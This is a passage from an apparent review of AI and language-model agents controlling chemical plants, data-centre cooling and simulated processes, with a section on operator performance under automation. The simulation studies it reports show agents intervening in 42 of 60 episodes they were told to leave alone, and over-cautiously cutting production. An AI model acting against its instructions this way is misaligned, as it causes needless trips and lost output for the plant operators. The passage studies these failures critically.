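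Operators used to adjust the two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), a Yokogawa-sponsored article. That is about 3,360 adjustments over 35 days. Rain or snow could upset the column by suddenly changing the air temperature. Staff quoted in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* say they had tried and failed to automate the job with the existing control system and with advanced process control.

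The project began in August 2020 with a government subsidy. Yokogawa (2022) checked the simulator-trained controller against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. The engineers then compared its suggestions with live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied. Operators entered its suggestions by hand for six months. The team retrained the controller if its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear.

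Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency also lists a joint case by Yokogawa and JSR among its examples of how to assess the reliability of plant AI (FDMA, 2021). The project's leaders at the two companies had both sat on the committee that wrote the government's guidelines on the subject, so they knew what a careful assessment required but were not independent.

The AI had direct control for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. It moved the valves itself, whereas most AI in plants only advises or changes setpoints. All the product met its specification, and no operator took over. But one staff member recalls operators phoning several times to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, so the lack of takeovers partly reflects what operators were told on those calls.

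After a maintenance shutdown, the test continued for almost a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. Announcing the adoption, Yokogawa (2023) said that the same model had stayed in use after modifications to the plant during a shutdown, and cited this as evidence of its robustness. Yokogawa later wrote that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day run. If both statements refer to that shutdown, they conflict, and the evidence that the model works on a modified plant is weaker than it looked.

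Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said in 2026 that the system had been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model. That is a good record for a controller, but it is weak evidence of how the system would handle rare and dangerous events. The AI keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the staff would like to get within 2%.

People still watch the column. Kanokogi said after the first trial that staff had to monitor the AI from the control room, as they do PID loops. Sakura stressed that the AI was never the only safety barrier. Fixed rules limit what it can do, the older alarms and interlocks still work, and an operator can switch it off and return to conventional control.

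The most widely repeated result is a 40% cut in steam compared with manual operation. A footnote in the 2023 announcement limits this figure to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, a qualification that Control Global leaves out. If that steam was half of the column's total, the whole column used 20% less, and if it was a tenth, 4% less.

The choice of column helped as well. Sakura's team avoided loops where PID or predictive control already worked, and looked for a job with a clear objective, useful data and frequent manual work. This was sensible, but it means the result applies to jobs of that kind. The staff also hoped to use the AI on the downstream polymerisation process, which they expected to be difficult, but the success Sakura presented in 2026 was still limited to the one column.

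### Acid gas at Fadhili

Aramco used FKDPP for a larger job at its Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, controlling the acid gas removal unit. The unit washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with an amine solution, then heats the solution with steam to drive off the gases so the solution can be reused. Pumping less solution saves steam and power, but pumping too little leaves acid gas in the product.

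Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents were directly controlling the unit. The engineers trained the agents on a simulator and extended their control across the unit, section by section, in three phases. They connected the agents through the plant's existing control system, and Engineer Live reports that the safety and interlock functions remained intact.

Yokogawa reported initial results of 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use, and far fewer manual interventions. It said a detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement doesn't specify whether the comparison was with manual operation, the previous automatic controls or the same months a year earlier.

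The choice matters a lot in a unit like this because if the incoming gas contains 10% less acid gas than before, the unit needs roughly 10% less amine, whether a person or an AI controls it. A useful measure would be steam used per tonne of acid gas removed, at the same product purity and in similar weather. "Far fewer" interventions means that operators still made some, and it would be useful to know what they corrected.

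### What Honeywell's system may do at Borouge

FKDPP makes small adjustments continuously, but Honeywell's Experion Cognition, which Borouge tested at Ruwais, acts only when something goes wrong, using a response that people have approved in advance. One of its agents looks for sensors that have frozen or drifted, a second uses machine learning to find unusual patterns across the process, and a third follows fixed rules.

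A small language model helps turn a company's written procedures into automated instructions. Where no procedure exists, engineers can answer its questions instead. It does not make up responses while the plant is running. Colin Hams of Honeywell told Control Global that the company's own process experts verify every situation before operators can use it. The AI mainly identifies which known situation the plant is in.

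Control Global's *Experion updates advance modular upgrades, AI operations and cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Honeywell's Experion system can either guide an operator through a response or carry out approved actions by itself. Graeme Laycock of Honeywell put more emphasis on the operator, who can pause the system, review its planned actions, and approve or reject them (Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* (2026)). Both descriptions can be true if each company using the system decides which actions need approval. By default, Honeywell's control system has no access to the safety controller.

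The software can, on its own, replace a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. Any PID loop that uses the sensor then responds to that value, so the replacement can move a valve.

In January 2026 Borouge said that it had completed a proof of concept of the system in a live plant, following trials in 2025, according to *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) by WAM, the Emirati news agency. In June Honeywell promised a commercial release in the third quarter. In November Borouge International still described the project as a completed proof of concept and a step towards an AI-driven control room, according to WAM's *Borouge International accelerates AI, digitalisation deployment* (2026). There is no public evidence that the system is in routine use at Borouge, and Honeywell has not published a list of the actions that Borouge let the system take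 without approval.

According to the same November report, the company has already deployed a separate AI-enabled optimisation system on three ethane crackers and 20 furnaces. WAM describes it as supporting faster decisions.

Borouge estimates that the system in the Honeywell trial could raise efficiency by up to 20%, cut downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. If the furnace in the pilot trips five times a year, preventing 20% of those trips would mean one fewer a year, which a short trial could hardly measure.

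### Cooling Google's data centres

The best-known case outside the process industries is the cooling of Google's data centres. Google and its AI company DeepMind first built a system that recommended settings to the operators, then let it act directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes the second version. Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the one with the lowest predicted use among those that meet the safety constraints. This is closer to predictive control with a learned model than to FKDPP.

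Google's system has several safeguards. The AI discards actions when it has low confidence in its prediction. It checks the rest against limits the operators set, and the local control system checks the instructions again before carrying them out. Operators can switch from AI control to ordinary rule-based control at any time. Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, even though this reduced the savings.

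The saving rose from 12% at the launch to about 30% after nine months, relative to a baseline from before the AI took control. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reported that later experiments at two other facilities saved about 9% and 13%, compared with the rule-based control already in place.

Cooling is a low-risk task to hand to AI first, because if a data hall gets too warm, its operators can move the computing elsewhere or shut servers down, and nothing toxic or explosive escapes. Companies are still cautious about similar systems. When Honeywell Technologies launched AI software for running buildings in October 2026, its chief technology officer said that humans would run it for now (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*).

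### What the savings are measured against

Almost all the figures from Yokkaichi, Fadhili and Ruwais come from the company that runs the plant or the one that sold it the software. Even if the steam meters at Yokkaichi are accurate, a comparison with manual control doesn't show how much steam the AI saves over a well-designed predictive controller. Suppose manual operation uses 100 units of steam and the AI uses 60. The AI saves a third compared with a predictive controller that uses 90, but less than 8% compared with one that uses 65. In the second case, a company might prefer the predictive controller because its engineers already understand it.

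ENEOS Materials has a reasonable answer to this, because its engineers had tried conventional automation and failed. They have not published the details of those attempts, so an outsider can't tell whether the problem was too hard for predictive control or the company gave up early. The team now has four years of data from the column and a simulator of it. A specialist in predictive control could use both to design a rival controller, and the plant could alternate weekly between that controller and the AI.

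A reported saving can also be too high if operators switch the AI off when the plant is disturbed. Suppose manual control uses 100 units of steam in a calm hour and 130 in a disturbed one, and a tenth of all hours are disturbed. The manual average is 103. An AI that uses 95 units in calm hours, and that operators switch off in every disturbed hour, appears to save almost 8% against that average, but its true saving in the hours it ran is 5%. To rule this out, a company would have to publish how many hours the AI was in service, how often operators overrode it, and why. The announcements from Fadhili and Ruwais include none of this information, and none of the vendors reports how many similar projects it has abandoned.

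The result for a whole site isn't simply the sum of the results from single units. The controller at Yokkaichi saves steam by using as much waste heat as it can get. If the company put similar controllers on five columns that share one source of waste heat, each would draw as much as it could, and there might not be enough for all of them. A person or other software would then have to decide which column got less.

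## Language-model agents that handle abnormal situations

Honeywell's system at Ruwais can use only responses that people have approved in advance. A language-model agent could choose a response during an upset, even for a combination of faults that no procedure covers. Researchers have tested such agents mostly on simulated plants. In the most complete test so far, an agent kept a simulated plant running as reliably as conventional controls designed for that plant, but so did a short table of fixed rules.

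### From alarm to action

Most of these agents share one design, which Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, set out as a loop. Software condenses the plant's data into a summary. The language model works out a likely cause and proposes an action, and a validator accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. If no proposal passes, a prepared fallback takes over. In symbols, the model draws an action

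a ~ π(· | x, f, k, h)

and the software carries it out only if V(x, a) = accept. Here x is the state of the plant, f the detected fault, k the relevant plant knowledge, h the reasons for earlier rejections and V the validator. The sign ~ means that the model draws its answer from a probability distribution, so the same upset can produce different proposals. This is one reason to check each of them.

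Alhazmi built an agent of this kind for the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. Its summary contains figures that an operator would otherwise have to work out, such as the time left before a limit:

time to limit = margin / rate of change

If the pressure is 120 kPa below its limit and rising by 40 kPa an hour, the summary shows three hours until it reaches the limit. It also lists recent trends, valves that have reached the end of their travel, and measurements that contradict each other.

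The model must choose one diagnosis and one action. The 12 possible diagnoses include "unknown" and "none". For its action, the model can change one of nine setpoints, switch on either of two protective control schemes, start one of four prepared procedures (such as cutting production by 25% or 50%), do nothing, or order a shutdown. It cannot move a valve directly, because the regulatory loops do that in response to the new setpoints.

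The validator first applies fixed limits on the range and size of a change, the time since the last one and the total number of actions. For setpoint changes and new control schemes, it also simulates the next six hours twice, once with the action and once without. It rejects an action that would cause a trip, make one happen more than six minutes sooner, or reduce the pressure or temperature margin too far. After a rejection, the model may revise its proposal once.

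### The Tennessee Eastman experiment

Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise each time, for a total of 39 episodes of up to 48 hours. Five scenarios needed no action because the basic loops could handle them, five ended in a trip if nobody intervened, and three required a change in product grade that the basic loops could not make.

| Control above the basic loops | Episodes within all limits (of 39) | Model cost per episode |
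|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – |
| Conventional composition trims and overrides | 39 | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | $0.07 |

All 15 trips that occurred without an agent were in the five dangerous scenarios. The main model, Sonnet-5 at high effort, prevented every one, and the cheapest model did equally well at about a thirtieth of the cost. Alhazmi concludes that the result depends on the software around the model, and that a company could replace the model.

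In one of the dangerous scenarios, a change in feed composition trips the plant after about six hours. In one run of this scenario, a pressure alarm started the agent at 2.9 hours. The model used the simulator to try out the composition trims, which correct the reactor feed. It then diagnosed a composition upset and proposed switching the trims on. The validator accepted the proposal after running its own simulation, and the trims came on three minutes after the alarm. The model later cut production and adjusted the reactor's level, and the plant ran for the full 48 hours.

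The agent was more cautious than the conventional controls. Across the 15 dangerous episodes, it ran one reactant feed about 19% lower, but the average peak pressure was only slightly lower, at 2,774 kPa against 2,797. Both are well below the 3,000 kPa at which the plant shuts down automatically, so a company might object to the lost production. Alhazmi attributes the caution to the model's instructions to put safety above output, and suggests adding an instruction to restore production once the plant is safe.

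### Why fixed rules did as well

The agent's most important action was to switch the composition trims back on, and an engineer would normally have left them on.

Alhazmi replaced the language model with a fixed table of rules to see how much reasoning the task required. The table cut production when the pressure became critical, switched on the protective schemes when alarms persisted, and adjusted the matching setpoint when a level alarm sounded. It used the same summary, commands and validator, and it kept the plant within limits as often as the model did.

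The rules worked because the same few protections were enough in every dangerous scenario, so switching them on did not depend on whether the feed had changed composition or failed. The rule table named the right cause in only 2 of the 15 dangerous episodes, while the model did so in all 15.

That comparison makes the model look better than it was. Alhazmi counted a diagnosis as correct if the model gave a right answer at any point in the episode, and some scenarios had two right answers. The model's final diagnosis was correct less often. The rule table responded to alarms without trying to reason about causes. The generous scoring may also help explain why the result looks so much better than Kim's for language models on the same simulated plant.

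A correct diagnosis is still useful because someone has to repair the fault, and it can also affect the response. In the hardest scenario, a feed disturbance at high production, Sonnet-5 at low effort wrongly diagnosed a sticking valve. It switched on the overrides and kept changing setpoints until the stripper, the vessel that purifies the product, overfilled and tripped the plant at 11.6 hours. At high effort, with identical noise, the same model identified the feed problem. It switched on the trims and cut production in stages, which kept the vessels from overfilling while the trims took effect. However, this is only one pair of runs, and the rule table kept the plant from tripping in the same scenario without identifying the cause.

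As Alhazmi acknowledges, the experiment included no situation outside all the prepared protections and procedures. Such a situation would test reasoning much better, since rules can already handle the others. The result therefore supports using a language model to choose among prepared remedies, but it is little evidence that the model could find a new one.

### Three trips and 42 needless interventions

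The four model configurations ran 156 episodes, and three ended in a trip. One was the low-effort misdiagnosis. GLM-5.2 caused the other two. In one, it mistook a random disturbance for several simultaneous faults, although the basic loops could handle the disturbance. It switched on both protective schemes, cut production and moved setpoints, until the stripper ran empty at 16.5 hours. In the other, it correctly diagnosed a composition upset and switched on the trims, but then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not occurred. Its subsequent setpoint changes overfilled the stripper.

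Every action that led to these trips had passed the validator. The validator checked one action at a time, and its simulator did not include the actual disturbance, so a series of changes that each looked safe could still drain or fill a vessel. Alhazmi suggests checking the whole course of events as it develops.

The agents also intervened far too often. They acted in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no action, although they had been instructed to leave self-correcting disturbances alone. One of these interventions caused the trip that emptied the stripper, and the other 41 did no serious harm. With the basic loops alone, the plant would not have tripped in any of these episodes.

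This matters more in a working plant, where ordinary disturbances greatly outnumber dangerous ones. If a plant had 50 ordinary disturbances a year and the agent turned one in 60 into a trip, it would cause almost one unnecessary trip a year:

50 / 60 ≈ 0.8

The estimate is very rough because it is based on a single trip that one of the models caused. But a fair trial would have to count the trips an agent causes as well as those it prevents.

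### One missing subtraction

The summary also determines which problems the model acts on. Its first version gave the distance to every safety limit, but for each production target it listed only the setpoint and the measurement. When Alhazmi lowered the target for the product grade from 54 to 40 mol%, the model did nothing in any of the three runs, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points from its target.

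Alhazmi then added the difference between each target and its measured value to the summary. With only this change, the model corrected the grade in all nine product-change episodes instead of six, and the average error fell from 4.8 to 0.3 mol%. The original summary already contained the targets and measured values, so the model could have calculated the differences by subtraction.

That fix is easy once an engineer knows about the problem. But an agent meant for unforeseen upsets still depends on engineers to anticipate what information it will need, and nobody may know in advance which quantity the summary should highlight.

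### Does the validator help?

In Alhazmi's tests, the main model still kept the plant within limits in all 39 episodes after the simulation check was removed, and again in all 39 with the whole validator removed. In the original runs, the simulation check had rejected nothing and the fixed limits had rejected only three proposals, all at or just beyond a limit. These results are evidence against the claim in the tutorial by Vyas and colleagues that the validator is "the single most consequential design decision" in such a system.

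The agent still had some protection in these tests, because it could itself consult the simulator and had no command for moving valves. Alhazmi removed the validator only for the main model. The validator may have mattered more for GLM-5.2, which had 27 proposals rejected in the original runs.

Vyas and Mercangöz compared validators more directly in OperAItor. Their simulated plant converts isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, then separates the liquids in a distillation column. It has eight control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of duty and standby pumps, and 11 protective interlocks, six of which stop the plant. An agent may propose up to three commands at once, such as starting a standby pump, changing a setpoint or cutting production. If the validator rejects the proposal, the agent has three more attempts.

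The tests covered 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The table gives the number of stops with each combination of language model and validator.

| Validator | What it checks | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only that the command exists and is within range | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language-model judge | A second call to the same model reviews the plan | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
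| Simulation | The predicted effect over the next 30 minutes | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | Evidence, hazard, authority and procedure | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | Both | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The fixed rules are meant to catch cases where an agent diagnoses a problem correctly but proposes a bad action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly identifies a loss of cooling but relies on a suspect flow meter or exceeds its authority. The agent must therefore submit a record with each proposal. The rules check that the record is complete, that its evidence appears in a trusted log, that it identifies the relevant hazard, and that the agent has the authority to act and has followed the procedure. The model's own diagnosis does not count as evidence. A proposal that fails any of these checks is rejected.

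For GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 and Mistral, the number of stops fell from 18 to seven without a validator. Adding a validator changed the total by two at most, and for Qwen3 the fixed rules made it slightly worse. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, so differences this small could be chance.

The differences were much larger for Llama, the smallest model. The language-model judge increased Llama's stops from 13 to 15. A judge that runs on the same model may repeat the mistakes it is supposed to catch, and it uses a description of the plant without calculating what an action will do. In separate runs where GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes, the judge increased stops from nine to 11, approving some actions that led to trips and blocking others that might have helped. In those runs, the fixed rules and the simulation each reduced stops to five when used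 alone, and to six when used together.

The fixed rules cut Llama's stops from 13 to seven, but perhaps not by blocking bad actions. In four scenarios where a single pump failed, Llama took no action without a validator. With the rules, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes, which blocking can't explain because there were no actions to block. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the required record and the feedback may have steered the model towards a usable command, although their experiment can't separate this from other differences between the set-ups. They also co-wrote *ADMITBench*, so they were testing rules they had helped to develop.

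### When another attempt does not help

A validator can also reject every proposal a model makes. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested two older small models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, on a simulated mixing unit and a simulated reactor. On the mixing unit, with ten runs for each of five kinds of fault, GPT-4.1-mini handled all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini handled 41. On the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23.

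Feedback corrected some mistakes but not others. When a pump failed or a pipe clogged in the mixing unit, GPT-4o-mini recovered from every initial error. But when the reactor's cooling valve stuck almost closed, none of the runs that began with a rejected proposal succeeded. In six of the ten runs, the model used up its attempts and a programmed fallback took over. Vyas and colleagues conclude that retries fix occasional mistakes but do not help a model that keeps misunderstanding the fault.

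Any validator that uses a simulator is also limited to testing actions against faults that someone has already modelled. It cannot properly check a response to a new kind of fault, which is when a company would most want a reliable check.

### Seven cases that were hard to save

In OperAItor, most combinations of model and validator failed in the same seven scenarios. Four involved a loss of cooling in the condenser, and three involved a leak from the reflux drum, which collects the condensed liquid.

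An agent could usually prevent the remaining 11 of the original 18 stops. Eight of those involved a failed pump with a working standby, which an ordinary interlock can start without AI. Vyas and Mercangöz did not run the scenarios with a rule-based controller, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required a language model.

An agent can make an upset worse. In one run with the leaking drum and no validator, the leak began at ten minutes, and the agent lowered the drum's level setpoint while liquid was escaping. The level loop responded by drawing off more product, and the plant stopped at about 23 minutes instead of 46.

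Stopping the product flow would not have been enough either. In normal operation, about 153 kmol an hour of condensed liquid enters the drum. Of this, 80 returns to the column as reflux and 73 leaves as product. With a leak of 100 and no product flow, the drum still loses

80 + 100 − 153 = 27 kmol an hour

The agent also had to reduce the reflux. Using the simulation as a validator, it cut production and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column, which reduced the demand for reflux. The plant then kept running until the leak ended.

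In additional trials on six failed scenarios, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini also received descriptions of the loops and the process, but in several trials they still proposed more reflux while the drum was draining.

The condenser failures may have no remedy among the permitted actions. The fault reduces the condenser's effectiveness to 0.2. Its cooling-water valve is normally about 60% open, so opening it fully restores only about a third of the normal cooling:

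1.0 × 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 0.33

Vyas and Mercangöz tested the available actions one at a time on the simulator, and none kept the plant within its limits. A combination might still work. If none does, the best response is to call a person or shut the plant down in a controlled way. Their main score counts every stop as a failure, so a sensible shutdown scores the same as a careless one.

### What the simulations make easier

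OperAItor pauses the plant while the agent and validator work. With the simulation as validator, an average decision took 118 seconds with GPT-5 nano and 405 seconds with Mistral, which ran on a local computer. In a real plant, the upset would continue during that time.

For example, a failed reflux pump stops the simulated plant after 6.9 minutes. The monitor took about two minutes to confirm this fault in a separate test, leaving

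6.9 − 2.0 = 4.9 minutes, or 294 seconds

GPT-5 nano could respond in time at its average speed, but Mistral could not. Some of the stops that Mistral avoided with this validator would probably have happened if the simulation had kept running while the model responded. Checking only the fixed rules was faster, at 28 seconds with GPT-5 nano. Alhazmi instead delayed every accepted action by three minutes, which is more realistic, but the delay does not vary with the model's speed.

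OperAItor's validator also uses an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its true current state and active faults. No company has such a copy of a real plant. Dirty heat exchangers, worn valves and faulty sensors all make a simulator less accurate. Alhazmi's simulator was not given the true disturbance, so it was closer to what an operator might have. But because it lacked that information, it also approved actions that later contributed to a trip.

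OperAItor, like Alhazmi's study, had no human operators for comparison. An experienced operator with three hours to respond might also have switched on the composition trims, cut production and kept the plant running. A fair comparison would test operators both with the agent's summary and simulator and with their usual screens. Otherwise, it would be hard to tell whether the language model or the extra information led to a better result.

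Both studies also lack a comparison with model predictive control. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) compares model predictive control, PID control, and language-model agents with and without a validator on a simulated distillation process. The paper recommends predictive control for routine regulation and a language model with a validator only when the plant needs a new plan. The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues advises against language models when a rule base already covers the faults or when the process needs a response within milliseconds.

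### Trials on physical equipment

When Alhazmi's paper appeared in August 2026, no published study had measured how well this kind of language-model control carries over from a simulator to a real plant. Most related work is also at an early stage. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications and placed 75% at the prototype or early validation stage. Only eight (9.1%) contained evidence aimed at deployment. One reason may be that experiments on physical hardware are slow and demanding to set up, as *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes.

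*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes a small laboratory test in which the process kept running while a language model decided what to do. The model set the power of two small heaters, one of them cooled by a fan, to hold their average temperature at a target. GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so this result is weak evidence of how accurate current ones are.

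Decisions took 34 seconds on average with the real heaters, but only 12 seconds with a simulation that paused while the model worked. The real heaters stayed on, so temperatures kept changing between attempts. The new readings conflicted with the model's predictions, so more proposals were rejected and decisions took longer. A faster model would reduce this problem, but a fast disturbance could still change conditions in the plant before the model finished.

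Researchers are now connecting language models to larger equipment. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent for a commercial air-handling system that dries air for a test chamber to a frost point near −40 °C. Every setpoint change goes through software that limits the new value, the size of the change, the total change in an hour and over a longer period, and how often changes can be made. The software then reads the setpoint back and records whether the equipment accepted the command.

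The limits on total change address a weakness in Alhazmi's validator. Suppose an agent may raise a temperature setpoint by 0.5 °C every five minutes. Without an hourly limit, it could raise the setpoint by 6 °C in an hour through 12 permitted steps. A limit of 2 °C an hour would block the fifth step, even if it looked harmless, but would also slow the agent when a large change was needed.

The Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility in California, has deployed what *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) describes as the first particle accelerator control system driven by a language model. An accelerator is a more demanding setting than a pair of laboratory heaters, but its beam can usually be switched off almost at once, whereas a chemical reactor may still hold hot, pressurised material after its feed has stopped.

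## How operators perform when AI advises or replaces them

Operators can switch the AI off at Yokkaichi and pause it at Ruwais, and CISA and its partners want companies to keep a person in the loop. These safeguards rely on that person noticing the problem, understanding the plant and still knowing how to run it. Experiments in simulated control rooms give reasons to doubt all three, although most participants were students and most samples were small.

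### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on process plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to automate their work. Designers start with the tasks they understand well enough to program, which tend to be routine. The operator keeps the tasks designers could not work out how to automate, including most of the hard cases.

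The operator now has to check that the automation is working and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder. Research on vigilance had already found that people cannot keep their attention for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Checking the automation's decisions is harder still, because companies install computers to decide faster or weigh more information than a person can.

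Operators need practice to take over from an automatic system. A practised operator anticipates how the plant will respond and makes a few well-judged adjustments, while someone out of practice tends to overcorrect. Operators also recall what they know about the plant more easily if they use it often. They also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture, but an operator may have less time than that when an automatic system fails.

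The last irony is that operators of the most reliable automated systems may need the most training. Operators stay in practice if a system fails every week, but if it fails once in five years, some of them will never have dealt with a failure.

Operators can lose a lot of practice when AI takes over their work. At the Yokkaichi column, they used to adjust a valve every 15 minutes, or roughly 35,000 times a year. If five crews shared the work equally, each made about 7,000 adjustments a year. An operator who joined after the AI took over may have made almost none.

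Bainbridge's argument covers lapses of attention, loss of skill, over-reliance on the machine and slowness in taking over from it. These problems need separate evidence because they call for different remedies. For example, more breaks may help a bored operator but won't restore a lost skill.

### Four hours of waiting

Thornburg, Peterse and Liu, in *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, tested what happens when a quiet shift suddenly becomes busy. They had 36 volunteers watch a simulated nuclear plant for four hours. The volunteers had an average age of 22.6, no nuclear experience and 10 to 15 minutes of training. They copied down readings every half hour and answered a question from a simulated supervisor every 20 minutes.

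Each volunteer received one alarm, after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours, and had to clear it by following a written procedure. The researchers expected this to take about 20 minutes. Half of the volunteers could use the internet, phones or books while they waited.

| Alarm came after | Time left in the session | Cleared it, no distractions allowed | Cleared it, distractions allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
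| 1.5 hours | 150 minutes | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| 2.5 hours | 90 minutes | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3.5 hours | 30 minutes | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 12 (33%) |

The fall from 92% to 33% exaggerates the effect of waiting. People who cleared the alarm took 51 minutes on average, so many of those who had only 30 minutes would probably have run out of time even if fully alert. The comparison between 1.5 and 2.5 hours is fairer, but the difference is only four people. If waiting had no effect, a gap at least that large would still arise about 15% of the time.

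The effect of distractions has better support. Fourteen of 18 people cleared the alarm without distractions, compared with 8 of 18 with distractions (p = 0.046).

Video recordings showed that the volunteers spent 49% of the time looking only at the main display and 44% looking at something unrelated. People without phones or books often looked around the laboratory. But how long someone had watched the display before the alarm did not predict how well they handled the alarm. Thornburg and colleagues suspect that confusing procedures and the short training explain some of the differences in how well people did.

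The 51 minutes, about two and a half times the expected 20, also suggest that takeover can be slow. But no group had been actively running the plant before its alarm, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of sitting idle from that of inexperience.

### Losing the skill

The best evidence on skill loss comes from other professions. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even though many rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks involved, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

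*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports signs of a similar loss among doctors. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that helps doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall.

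An operator who is out of practice may likewise remember how to change a setpoint but find it harder to work out why the pressure is rising. That would be a serious loss, because diagnosis is much of what an operator contributes during an upset.

### Ranked alarms and AI advice in a formaldehyde plant

The most detailed experiments on a chemical process used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. *Managing the unexpected* tested 92 people in four groups of 23. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. The first group, the baseline, had unranked alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms ranked by priority, the third had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these and advice from an AI system.

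Everyone faced the same three faults:

- **Pressure-control failure:** the automatic control of the pressure in a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
- **Nitrogen-supply failure:** the participant had to switch the tank to a backup supply that started slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
- **Cooling failure with an alarm flood:** only a field operator could repair the fault, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

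Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, explain how the AI adviser worked. It used a probability model of the plant to look for readings that do not belong together. For readings e₁ to eₙ, it calculated

conflict = log[P(e₁) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, …, eₙ)]

A positive result means the readings are less likely to occur together than if they were independent. Suppose the nitrogen controller is in automatic mode 90% of the time and the flow is low 10% of the time, but both are true only 1% of the time. The ratio is 0.09 / 0.01 = 9, so the conflict is positive. The adviser then looked for a fault, such as a failed control valve, that would remove the conflict.

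Next it compared the possible actions by expected utility, looking up to ten minutes ahead:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

Here, a is an action, h is a possible outcome, U is the value of that outcome and e is the evidence. In the pressure-control failure, this model recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 m³ an hour, and a reinforcement-learning program narrowed this to 5.6 m³ an hour. If the program's figure had been outside the range, the screen would have shown only the range. The participant still had to adjust the flow.

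The researchers analysed data from 87 people. During the alarm flood, people with ranked alarms failed less often than the baseline group (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002). Both groups had about the same number of alarms (p = 0.58), so the benefit probably came from knowing which alarms mattered. The ranked-alarm group's longer "response time" is a better result, because the paper defines this measure as a survival time in the flood scenario, although it treats the longer time as a drawback.

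The researchers made 31 comparisons between these two groups and found seven with a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce one or two. The benefit of ranked alarms is therefore probably real, although the result for failures alone is not very strong.

AI advice made people much faster at handling the two simpler faults. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 21 people who had the advice with 21 who didn't. Both groups had on-screen procedures and ranked alarms.

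| Average time in seconds | Without AI advice | With AI advice | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action, pressure-control failure | 276 | 107 | below 0.01 |
| First action, nitrogen-supply failure | 267 | 63 | below 0.01 |
| First action, alarm flood | 190 | 117 | 0.14 |
| "Response time", alarm flood | 788 | 680 | 0.08 |

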